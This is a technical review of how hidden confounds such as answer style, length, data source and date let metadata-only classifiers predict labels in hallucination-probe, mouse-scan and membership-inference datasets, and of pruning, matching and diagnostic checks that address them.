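| Features removed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.689 | 0.715 |
| Number of negation words | 0.625 | 0.641 |
| Opening negation | 0.689 | 0.714 |
| Both negation features | 0.582 | 0.592 |
| Hedging | 0.680 | 0.707 |
| Number of words | 0.684 | 0.709 |
| Average word length | 0.688 | 0.690 |
| Share of different words | 0.689 | 0.718 |
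| The last three features together | 0.685 | 0.674 |

Most of the signal comes from negation. Removing only the opening-negation feature barely lowers the classifier's performance, because the count of negation words still includes an opening "No". Removing both features eliminates more than half of the classifier's margin over chance.

Negation strongly predicts the label because each question invites a false belief, which the incorrect answer states and the correct answer often denies. The word "no" occurs in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. A quarter of the correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the incorrect ones. Length hardly differs, averaging 9.4 words for correct answers and 8.6 for incorrect ones.

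Checking only length would therefore miss the main confound. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.546 for length alone on a larger version of TruthfulQA, more than 0.34 below that of its probes, and describes this as "ruling out length shortcuts". Length clearly can't explain most of the probes' success, but the check doesn't show whether the probes rely on negation.

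### When a denial is the right answer

Namjoo and colleagues warn that negation is partly a legitimate cue. For example, the truthful answer to "What happens if you break a mirror?" is that nothing in particular happens. Removing every trace of negation from a probe's activations would therefore risk over-adjustment.

But negation predicts truth well only for questions that presuppose something false. A probe that had learned to treat denials as true would do well on TruthfulQA but would also label "Smoking does not cause cancer" as true. Such a probe might still be useful for flagging common misconceptions. A researcher who claims that it detects truth in general also needs to test it on false denials and true affirmations. Some probes fail on negated statements, including the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues.

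### Human-written right answers and model-written wrong ones

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other datasets. Two datasets of hallucinated answers scored higher than TruthfulQA:

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUC | Minimum label information |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.69 bits |
| MedHallu | 0.742 | 0.821 | 0.18 bits |
| TruthfulQA | 0.689 | 0.715 | 0.11 bits |

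PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was at the other end with an AUC of 0.509. The team ranked the datasets by AUC rather than accuracy because some have unbalanced labels. On SelfCheckGPT, for example, accuracy was 72.7%, about the same as the majority-class baseline, and the AUC was only 0.580.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the question-answering part of *HaluEval* from 10,000 existing questions with known answers. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question and then picked the more plausible one. The chosen answers are hard to recognise by their content. Asked whether single answers were hallucinated, ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time, far less often than a classifier using the six style features.

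The difference is almost entirely length. Hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and right answers 2.3, since a right answer is often just a name or a single word such as "Conservative". The instructions let ChatGPT use about five more words than the right answer, enough to triple the typical length, but it used nearly nine more on average. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the three length-related features, the AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.544.

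Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *MedHallu* in a similar way from medical research. The right answer to each question is the conclusion of a published paper, and Qwen2.5-14B wrote the wrong one. The instructions also allow about five extra words, but the right answers here are often several sentences long, and the instructions set no minimum length. *MedHallu* reports that each hallucinated answer is within 10% of the length of the right one, but all three hallucinated answers in its table of examples are much shorter than the right ones, including one with 14 words against 54.

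If those examples are typical, hallucinated answers are longer than truthful ones in HaluEval but shorter in MedHallu. A probe that learned from HaluEval to label long answers as hallucinated would then do worse than chance on MedHallu. The two kinds of answer in MedHallu also differ in ways other than length, since word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710 and all six features give 0.821. For example, the paper conclusions use phrases such as "our findings implicate", while Qwen's answers usually address the question directly.

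Both datasets have a generation confound, because people wrote all the right answers and a language model wrote all the hallucinated ones. A metadata column naming the writer would therefore carry the full 1 bit of information about the label. The six features predict the label partly by indicating who wrote the answer. A probe can do the same, probably much better, because a language model's activations contain far more information about style than the six features do. Reweighting can't separate the writer from the label, since neither dataset contains a right answer by the model or a hallucinated one by a person. To separate them, the datasets' builders would have to get both kinds of answer from the same writer, or let a model answer freely and label its answers afterwards.

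A confound can also spread when one dataset reuses examples from another. HaluBench's 14,900 test examples include 10,000 taken directly from HaluEval QA. Namjoo and colleagues predicted the labels of those examples from the six features with an AUC of 0.971, without using the question or the document the answer should be based on.

This casts doubt on part of *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a larger comparison that tested 22 hallucination detectors on six datasets. A simple text comparison, used as a baseline, had AUCs between 0.69 and 0.98 on the four datasets that supply a right and a wrong answer, and its score explained 81% of the variance in the detectors' scores on those four. The baseline was at chance on the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, which the paper describes as freely generated. The paper concludes that two probes, with AUCs of about 0.91 on HaluBench, detect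 something genuine.

The general warning about paired answers is sound, but the conclusion about HaluBench is not well supported. About two thirds of their 500-example sample had the length confound, unless the sample excluded examples from HaluEval. Their baseline could easily have missed this because its formula, as printed, measures the similarity between a question's right and wrong answers. That gives one number per pair, which can't show which answer is right. A classifier trained on length would have been a better control.

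### Length when a model writes every answer

Letting a model answer freely removes the difference between human and model writers, but length can still predict the label. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sorted RAGTruth responses by length. For one model, the share of responses with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

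Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared length with established hallucination detectors. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets, and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers. These are the average AUCs when the prompt included five example questions with answers:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
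| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Eigenscore measures how much the model's activations vary across ten answers to the same question, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies. With Llama, both did slightly better than average answer length, but with Mistral, Eigenscore did worse than average length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral, so it may largely measure length. But the correlation could also arise because a model that is unsure of an answer gives longer and more varied answers.

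The labelling method can greatly exaggerate the link. Many studies label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is below 0.3. Janiak and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It replies in a 12-word sentence that Jane Austen wrote the book and that it came out in 1813, while the reference answer is just "1813". One of the 12 words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and the score is

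2 × (1/12 × 1) / (1/12 + 1) = 0.15

The correct answer therefore counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, so does every answer of six words or more. When Mistral answered without example questions, answer length predicted the ROUGE labels with an average AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.644 for GPT-4o mini's labels. Janiak and colleagues also had people label 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. On a scale where 0 is roughly chance, agreement with the human labels was 0.723 for GPT-4o mini and 0.142 for ROUGE.

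A study of chest X-rays shows how a length effect can depend on the question. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six vision-language models three questions about each of 856 images, which gave 15,408 responses. One question asked the model to describe all the findings, another to suggest a possible diagnosis, and the third to say whether a particular finding was present. To detect hallucinations, a program compared the medical terms in each response with the findings in the radiologist's report.

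Response length alone predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.843. A logistic regression that also used the model's stated confidence, the type of query and the complexity of the case reached 0.858. Elsewhere the paper gives an AUC of 0.782 for length across all models. A logistic regression on one variable ranks responses in the same order as the variable itself, so the two AUCs for length probably come from different sets of responses.

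Part of the effect of length comes from the type of query. Responses to the yes-or-no query averaged 299 characters, and between 21% and 65% of them contained an error, depending on the model. Responses to the diagnosis query averaged 1,876 characters, and for the five models that write free text, at least 96% contained an error. A detector that used only the type of query would therefore do well on the pooled data. Within a single type, the AUC of length was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no queries.

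Wang and Li attribute the failure on yes-or-no queries to the narrow range of lengths. Differences between models may also have contributed. Qwen2-VL averaged 207 characters on these queries and made errors in 65% of its responses, while LLaVA-NeXT averaged 396 characters and made errors in 21%. Pooling these two models makes longer responses seem less likely to contain errors, regardless of how length relates to errors within each model.

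The four-variable regression couldn't account for either problem because it didn't include the model that wrote the response or any interaction between length and type of query. The gain of 0.015 over length alone may therefore understate how well the metadata predict the label. Boosted trees with that model as a fifth variable would be a better test.

### Pruning guided by the classifier

Balancing the data can work well when the confound is a single feature. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched hallucinated and correct answers within narrow bands of length. Length alone then predicted hallucination with an AUC between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Matching on six features, however, would produce too many small cells.

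Namjoo and colleagues instead used their classifier to choose which pairs to remove. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, works as follows:

1. Fit the logistic regression to all the pairs. Each feature *f* gets a weight *β*_*f*, which shows how strongly the classifier relies on it.
2. For each feature, compute the average difference between correct and incorrect answers across the dataset, in standard deviations.
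3. Compute the same difference within each pair *i*, written Δ*z*_*i,f*. The pair's score is *b*_*i* = Σ |*β*_*f*| |Δ*z*_*i,f*|, where the sum covers only the features whose difference has the same sign in the pair as in the whole dataset.
4. Remove the pair with the highest score. Refit the classifier, recompute all the scores and repeat until the cross-validated AUC is at or below a chosen threshold.
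5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that leave the AUC at or below the threshold. Repeat until no more pairs can return.

For example, suppose negation has a weight of 0.8 and word count a weight of 0.2, and correct answers have more of both on average. In one pair, the correct answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negation but is 0.5 standard deviations shorter. Only negation follows the overall pattern, so the pair's score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. A pair in which the incorrect answer has more negation and more words scores 0 on these two features, and is valuable because it counteracts the confound.

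With a threshold of 0.53, the algorithm removed 403 of the 790 pairs and then restored 89. Namjoo and colleagues released the resulting 476 pairs as TruthfulQA-476. On this set, the six-feature AUC is 0.528 (interval 0.503 to 0.557) and the accuracy is 52.2%. When the team scored the pairs only once and removed them in that fixed order, instead of refitting after each removal, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

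The team also tried AFLite, an older method that removes the pairs a classifier can most easily predict from text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the answers' meaning and style. With 476 pairs left, the six-feature AUC was 0.603. Comparing the methods on this AUC favours Audit-Prune, which directly minimises it. A separate drawback of AFLite for truthfulness data is that it may remove a pair simply because the truth is easy to recognise.

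Pruning also changed the mix of topics. All 37 question categories kept at least one pair, but only 6 of 22 superstition pairs and 1 of 10 politics pairs remained, compared with 78 of 100 general misconceptions pairs. Pruning probably removed so many superstition pairs because their correct answer is often that nothing happens. The pruned dataset has fewer questions for which denial is the right response, so a probe's score on it measures a somewhat different ability.

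### Model rankings and probes after pruning

Namjoo and colleagues scored 14 open-weight models on both versions of the dataset to test whether the smaller one ranks them the same way. The rank correlation was 0.915, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.99. For comparison, 50 random subsets of the same size (476 pairs, after removing 314) had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full dataset, and only 8% of them fell below 0.915. Pruning changed the ranking slightly more than a typical random cut did. This is consistent with some models benefiting more from style than others, though chance could also explain it. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters, so the result provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

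In a second experiment, which is more relevant to probes, the team trained a logistic regression on each of nine models' fixed representations of the answers to predict truth. Six of the nine are ordinary language models, so the classifiers for those six are linear probes on final-layer activations. The team trained one version of each classifier on all 790 pairs, one on the 476 pruned pairs and one on random sets of 476 pairs.

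The main test used 131 new pairs on similar misconceptions, with the style reversed. The false answers are long, open with a negation and contain a hedge, while the true ones are short, plain statements. A classifier gets a pair right if it scores the true answer higher, so guessing would get about 50% of pairs right.

| Accuracy on reversed pairs | All 790 pairs | Random 476 | Pruned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
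| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |

These five improved significantly. The other four changed by between −1.5 and +5.3 percentage points, which could be noise. The Llama probe trained on all the pairs chose the false answer almost three times out of four, which is strong evidence that it relied on style. The random subsets rule out the smaller training set as the reason for the improvement. After pruning, the probes on Llama and BGE-large were still below 50%, so they may still rely partly on style.

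The reversed answers are awkward because a language model had to fit two or three negations into a sentence that still asserted the myth. One example in its instructions was "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads". Double negatives may partly explain why some classifiers failed. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between training sets, since all versions were tested on the same sentences.

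The team also checked whether pruning had damaged the classifiers. A language model wrote a true and a false answer to each of 131 neutral factual questions, with instructions to ignore style. None of the nine classifiers changed significantly on these pairs, which is some evidence that pruning had not damaged them. However, a classifier that used only the six style features and trained on the pruned data chose the true answer in 67.9% of the pairs, more often than any of the nine classifiers trained on the same data. True and false answers can therefore differ in style even when one model writes both and is told to ignore style, so the neutral questions can't show whether the nine classifiers recognise truth.

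### What the linear audit could have missed

Namjoo and colleagues used only logistic regression, so nobody has shown that boosted trees would also fail on the 476 pairs. Trees could find nonlinear effects or interactions, such as negation that predicts a true label in short answers and a false label in long ones.

The score of 0.528 also results from the pruning, which removed and restored pairs until the score was just under 0.53, so it can't serve as an independent check. New questions would provide one, as would a different classifier on the same pairs. A different classifier would be easy to run, but 476 pairs are too few to reveal a weak confound. With shuffled labels, the logistic regression's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.020, so tree-based classifiers would probably need an AUC of about 0.54 to be distinguishable from chance.

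Labels may also leak through features that Namjoo and colleagues didn't list. They tested one obvious gap by adding 13 words such as "without", "unable" and "rarely" to their list of negations, which changed the AUC on the full dataset by less than 0.0002. They didn't test punctuation, numbers or individual opening words on the pruned data. The features are also computed without the question, so they can't show, for example, whether correct answers repeat more of its wording. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove the dataset is free of leakage.

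They also cite an experiment by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to choose between the two TruthfulQA answers without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the six features on single answers. The gap doesn't measure how much of the style confound the six features miss, because the model could also use factual knowledge. For example, a reader can tell that "You grow watermelons in your stomach" is false without seeing the question.

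## Pooled mouse skull scans, where the source nearly fixes the label

In HaluEval and MedHallu, an answer's author determines its label. Collections that pool data from many laboratories can have nearly the same problem, because each laboratory usually studies only a few conditions. In *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, Schuler and Schuler (2026) measured the effect of this problem in a public collection of 5,814 three-dimensional X-ray scans of mouse skulls from 23 studies. They trained image networks instead of probes, but probes can be compared with metadata in the same way.

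### Study names against an image network

One network distinguished mutant mice from controls, and another predicted the mutated gene from among 16 labels. Both received only the scans. The metadata-only classifiers were logistic regressions. The one for separating mutants from controls used only the name of the study that contributed the scan, while the one for predicting the gene used study, strain, sex, life phase, treatment and zygosity (whether a mouse carries one or two copies of the mutation). Zygosity could not be used to separate mutants from controls because by definition it reveals whether a mouse is a mutant.

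| Accuracy on test scans | Mutant or control | Gene label |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.874 | 0.720 |
| Image network | 0.872 | 0.848 |

Looking up the study name detects mutants as well as the network does, because 78% of the controls come from four surveys of mouse strains that include no mutants, while some other studies contributed only mutants.

The network clearly predicts the gene labels better than the metadata does, with 112 of 132 test scans right against 95. Even so, knowing the study reduces the label's entropy by 69%, from 3.86 bits to 1.21. The metadata may also be able to predict the labels with accuracy above 0.720, because Schuler and Schuler did not try boosted trees, and in one group of mice zygosity separates the genes almost completely.

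### Labels that occur in only one source

A label is nested in a source if it occurs in no other source. All 16 gene labels are nested. Six are also the only gene label in their study, so recognising the study is enough to name the gene. The other ten come from two studies, Spry and Enhancer.

A constructed dataset of 200 examples shows why nesting is worse than an ordinary confound:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 |
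|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source B | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Source C | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose that some measurement, such as skull length or one dimension of a model's activations, has an average of *μ* + *a*(source) + *b*(label). The examples with labels 1 and 2 then differ on average by

[*a*(A) − *a*(B)] + [*b*(1) − *b*(2)]

The data determine only this sum. If it is 5, the sources may account for all of it or none of it, and more examples from the same two cells would only make the estimate more precise. A better network doesn't help, because a network that uses the source and one that uses the intended property can make identical predictions on all 100 examples. Residualising on source subtracts each source's average, which removes the whole difference, including any part due to the label. Reweighting would need examples of label 1 from source B, and there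 are none.

Labels 3 and 4 both come from source C, so *a*(C) cancels and the difference between them is *b*(3) − *b*(4). Separating the effects of label and source for labels 1 and 2 requires new data. Examples of label 1 from source B would be enough, as would controls from both sources if the effects of source and label simply add.

Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, or overlap. In *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025) checked for it in 27 brain-imaging datasets to learn whether scans differ because of the site or the participants. After they matched on age, sex and continent, 242 of the 351 pairs of datasets had fewer than 30 scans left. Their method returns no answer for such pairs, and they note that in many cases infinite data of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. An ordinary regression still gives an answer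 by extrapolating. In their simulations, this worked when the true relationship was a straight line, as the regression assumed, but could go badly wrong when it was curved.

### Performance within a study

Nine of the mouse studies contributed both mutants and controls to the test set, so their scans allow a fairer test of the mutant-or-control network. The other test scans come from studies where the study name determines the label. Specificity is the share of controls that the network correctly identifies.

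| Image network | All 422 scans | Nine studies with both groups | Other scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.796 | 0.321 | 0.956 |
| AUC | 0.927 | 0.729 | 0.992 |

The network mistook 68% of the controls from the nine studies for mutants, compared with 4% of those from the strain surveys. In the nine studies, it misclassified every control whose strain derives from C57BL/6J, a common laboratory mouse. A stricter threshold doesn't fix this, because the network gave most of these controls a mutant probability above 0.99.

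Even the AUC of 0.729 pools nine studies, so most of the mutant–control pairs behind it come from different studies and it isn't a true within-study figure. Only three studies had more than five test controls, and their separate AUCs were 0.85, 0.77 and 0.59.

Of the gene network's 20 errors, 18 confused labels that share both a study and a strain, although only eight of the 120 possible pairs of labels do. If each error had landed on a random wrong label, about 2.2 would have involved those eight pairs. Some errors also matched biological relationships. Six confused the three Sprouty genes, which belong to one family, and five confused labels linked to a single regulatory region. But laboratories tend to study related genes together and in the same strains, so these errors may reflect the source of the scans rather than biology.

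This pattern doesn't prove that the network recognises studies, because a network that accurately recognised mutant skulls would also rarely predict a gene from the wrong study. Within groups of the same study and strain, its accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.85, while always predicting the most common label gave 0.48 to 0.54. The network therefore detected something beyond study and strain in most groups, but this could be sex, zygosity or a difference in scanning.

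Schuler and Schuler also built a matched set of 924 scans, with equal numbers of mutants and controls of each sex in every combination of study, strain and life phase. A metadata-only classifier scored exactly at chance on it. A retrained network reached an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.79 within these combinations. The best classifier based on skull landmarks reached 0.72, and in two of three training runs the interval for the difference between it and the network included zero.

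When they held out whole studies, the network's average AUC fell to between 0.63 and 0.65. It scored at or below chance on a study of the gene *Shh*, in which the mutants have larger skulls than their controls. In the other studies, the mutants' skulls are smaller or about the same size. The network had apparently learned to associate small skulls with mutation.

### How an input reveals its source

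A study of hip X-rays had already shown how much of a classifier's success such variables can explain. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a classifier on 17,587 X-rays from a New York hospital system. It detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Hospital variables alone, such as the scanner and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, gave 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve on that. The team then tested the image classifier on sets in which the patients without fractures resembled those with fractures:

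| Variables matched | AUC of the image classifier |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has an interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so no clear signal remained once the metadata could no longer help predict the label. Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem.

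The design probably encouraged this result. The classifier used only the ten main directions of variation in the image features, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. Badgeley and colleagues also tested another team's hip-fracture model, which kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching, although they could match on fewer variables. That team had used twice as many training images and cropped each one to the hip joint. So an image classifier can learn to detect fractures without depending on the recorded variables.

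General-purpose image models also encode how a picture was taken and processed. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers, much like linear probes, on the fixed outputs of 47 such models. For some models trained on images with captions, the classifiers identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. Even with 95% of each photograph masked, they identified the camera's manufacturer at least 20% of the time for every caption-trained model, against 11% by chance.

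Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced this to associations between metadata and labels in the training data. They gave each class of images its own JPEG setting and varied how often the images received it. When the setting was unrelated to the class, a linear classifier could barely recover it from the trained network. As the association grew stronger, the setting became easier to recover and the network did worse on ordinary images. Resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture also became easier to recover, although the team had not linked them to the classes. A linear layer trained to hide the JPEG setting also hid some of the other traces.

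The mouse collection doesn't record which of three scanners made each scan, so nobody can check whether the network recognised the scanners, but recognising them wasn't necessary to predict the labels. A classifier that used only the coordinates of 94 skull landmarks, not image brightness, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.829 overall but was near chance in the nine studies with both groups. Differences in skull shape between strains are probably enough to reveal the study.

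Text has the same problem. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that detects drug abuse in clinical notes from two sites. If one site supplied notes chosen because they mention drug abuse, the classifier may learn to recognise that site's style, and will then overestimate drug abuse when the site sends ordinary notes. The paper compares many training methods and finds that removing the association between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. Removing it is possible only if both labels occur at both sites. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) applies a similar test to classifiers that closely resemble probes, trained on Llama 2's averaged embeddings.

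### Six diagnostic checks

Schuler and Schuler recommend six checks that use only the recorded metadata and the classifier's predictions. For a probe, the source could be a dataset, the model that wrote the text, or the benchmark that supplied the prompts.

1. Count the examples of each label in each source. The table shows which labels are nested, but not whether the classifier takes advantage of it.
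2. Score a metadata-only classifier, and use its score instead of chance as the reference for pooled accuracy. The score doesn't show how much of the classifier's own accuracy comes from metadata.
3. Score the classifier within each source, and within finer groups such as strain if possible. Accuracy that survives may still reflect something nobody recorded.
4. Measure how much probability the classifier gives to labels from the example's own source, and how many errors cross sources. The gene network gave 98.8% on average to genes from the right study. A perfect classifier would give 100%, so a high figure alone proves nothing.
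5. Before interpreting the errors, compare them with the other labels available in the same source. If nearly all of them stay within a source, their plausibility isn't extra evidence that the classifier learned the intended property.
6. Interpret a one-sided confusion only if it appears in both the validation and test data. On the test scans, the network often mistook *Spry4* for the other two Sprouty genes, but on the validation scans *Spry2* was the one it missed.

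The check of the counts comes first because some established tests for confounding shuffle the labels within each source, which changes nothing when a source has only one label. The counts show where this happens before anyone runs such a test.

The mouse data are an extreme case, so they don't show how well the checks detect weaker confounding. The checks also have no threshold for when confounding is too strong to ignore.

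### Source as a categorical variable

Schuler and Schuler gave each source its own column of zeros and ones. This works for 23 studies, but with thousands of web domains or user accounts, most columns would be almost all zeros.

A common shortcut is to merge the rare sources. Badgeley and colleagues kept the three most frequent technicians and radiologists and put everyone else in one category. Merging can hide a confound completely. Suppose 100 websites supply five statements each, and half of the websites have only true statements while the other half have only false ones. Source determines every label, but merging all the websites leaves one category that is half true and half false, which can't predict the label.

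Target encoding avoids this by replacing each source with an estimate of its share of positive labels. If a source has *n* training examples, *k* of them positive, and the overall share of positives is *μ*, the estimate is

(*k* + *mμ*) / (*n* + *m*)

The constant *m* pulls the estimates for small sources towards the overall share. With *μ* = 0.5 and *m* = 10, a source with three examples, all positive, gets 8/13, or about 0.62. Hernández (2026), in *When is simple target encoding optimal?*, compared such estimates on 24 real variables and found that a fixed *m*, such as the common default of 20, can do noticeably worse than an *m* fitted to the data when a variable has many rare values.

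Target encoding leaks the label if an example contributes to its own estimate. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *CatBoost* with an identifier that is unique to each example and unrelated to the label. With *μ* = 0.5 and *m* = 1, every positive training example gets 0.75 and every negative one gets 0.25, so a single split classifies the training data perfectly. Every test example gets 0.5, and test accuracy is 50%. The test score correctly shows that this identifier is useless, but when an identifier is slightly informative, the leak makes a classifier rely on it too heavily and neglect better variables. CatBoost, their boosting software, puts the training examples in random order and computes each estimate only from the examples before it.

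Rare sources also limit what the test can find. Hernández gives a quick estimate of the share of test examples whose source occurs at most once in the training data:

(*F*₁ + 2*F*₂) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the numbers of sources that occur exactly once and twice. With 1,000 training examples, 150 sources that occur once, and 60 that occur twice, the share is 27%. Even the best classifier has almost nothing to learn from for these examples.

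The amount of label information in the identifier is then uncertain too. If every source supplied one example, the data would be the same whether each source had only one kind of label or an even mixture. For the sparsest of his real variables, Hernández found that the range of possible values for this information was up to 0.65 bits wide. A low metadata-only score from a column of rare sources is therefore weak evidence that source doesn't matter.

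### Random splits and held-out sources

A random split puts most sources in both the training and test data, even if it keeps related examples together. The metadata-only classifier can learn each source's share of positives. Its score shows how well a probe could do on the dataset by recognising sources.

If the split holds out whole sources, the source column is useless at test time because every test source is new. Target encoding then usually gives all test examples the same value, since unseen categories fall back to the overall share, as *TabPrep* (2026) describes. A classifier with only that column scores at chance no matter how badly source and label are confounded, so its score can't be used to judge whether the dataset is clean. Other metadata, such as length, may still predict the labels in new sources, and a classifier trained on them is a fair baseline for a probe tested on the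 same sources.

Schuler and Schuler recommend choosing the evaluation to suit the claim:

| Claim about the classifier | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| It works on new examples from the same sources | Random split |
| It detects a difference associated with the label | Comparison within each source |
| It works on new sources | Split that holds out whole sources |

The last evaluation, which tests on held-out sources, can't be used for labels nested within a single source. Holding out the Spry study removes every Sprouty mutant from the training data, so no classifier could learn to identify those genes, and the same problem affects all 16 gene labels. When a label occurs in several sources, a network might still fail on a new source even if it had learned real effects of the mutations in its training data, because different mutations can change the skull in different ways.

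## Tests for training-data membership, and why subtracting the baseline fails

A membership test is used to infer whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A text the model trained on is called a member, and any other text is a non-member. Copyright holders want such tests to show that a company used their work. Researchers want them to detect contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions get into the training data and inflate the model's score. Most tests use the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens, since models tend to predict their training text slightly better than other text. Others use a probe trained on the model's activations.

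To evaluate a test, researchers need known members and non-members. Few companies publish their training data, so researchers often take members from websites the model probably trained on. They take non-members from texts that appeared after training ended, or from a different dataset. A test can then score well by detecting the date or source of a text.

Unlike truth or correctness, membership depends on what happened in training, not on what a text means. If members and non-members come from the same population, nobody can predict the label from the text alone. A baseline can therefore use the full wording, which the metadata-only test normally leaves out. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a confound. If every training text began with "The quick, brown fox jumps", a search for that phrase would identify the members almost perfectly, even if the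 model had retained nothing.

### Baselines that never query the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how widespread this problem was. Other teams had noticed it in one dataset, WikiMIA, at about the same time. Researchers call membership tests "attacks" because they can threaten privacy, and Das and colleagues call a baseline "blind" if it never queries the model. In the 2025 revision of their paper, blind baselines beat the best published attack on all eight datasets they examined. In six of the eight, the members and non-members have different dates:

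| Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA: Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and after 2022 | Members caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA: older books and books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 and after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv papers from before July 2020 and from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
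| arXiv papers from before March 2023 and from that month | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers from February and March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The false alarm rate here is the share of non-members that a test wrongly calls members.

The baselines are very simple. On WikiMIA, one program finds the latest date in each text and predicts "member" if that date falls before 2023. It catches 52.3% of members. The 94.7% figure comes from a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text, not their order. For the March 2023 papers, the baseline predicts "member" if a paper cites nothing from 2022 or later. It catches 10.6% of members with no false alarms.

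Word use differs even between papers from consecutive months. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term associated with a computer vision conference. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and the conference's submission deadline was also that month.

Matching the dates of the texts may not be enough either. In a dataset of books from Project Gutenberg, the members and non-members were all first published between 1850 and 1910, but the site added the non-members later. By then it had changed the preface it attaches to each book, for example by replacing links ending in ".htm" with ".html". A baseline that used such details identified 55.1% of members at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 18.8% for the best attack. When given only the text of the books, the baseline still identified 16.6%.

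These comparisons don't prove that the attacks relied on dates or formatting. The blind classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, an advantage many attacks don't have, and three of their leads in the table are tiny. The BookMIA result also depends on how the data is split. When Das and colleagues kept all of each author's books on the same side of the split, the blind AUC fell to 0.803, below the best attack's 0.880. That is still far above the 0.5 that a valid dataset would give, so a high attack score on BookMIA is poor evidence that a model remembers its training data.

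*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) demonstrates the error in a simulation with a privacy guarantee that limits how successful any attack can be. When the non-members came from a different distribution than the members, the attack's measured success exceeded that limit. The excess could only have come from the difference between the two groups.

### What remains when the two sets match

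The best remedy is to divide one pool of texts at random before training. Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, did this for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. He trained a model on 400 million pairs and held out others from the same shuffled collection. He also ran the attacks in the usual way, on a similar model with non-members from different datasets:

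| AUC | Different datasets | Same collection |
|---|---|---|
| Blind classifier on the captions' words | 0.984 | 0.501 |
| Similarity of image and caption | 0.759 | 0.511 |
| Classifier trained on likely members | 0.935 | 0.501 |
| Average similarity with parts of the model switched off at random | 0.983 | 0.526 |
| Loss and gradient size | 0.888 | 0.535 |

The last attack is Gomez's own and needs access to the model's weights. He reports that only this attack scores reliably above chance on the matched data. But its interval is ±0.006, and an interval of that width would also exclude 0.5 for two of the others. Either way, the attacks lose most of their original advantage over chance on the matched data.

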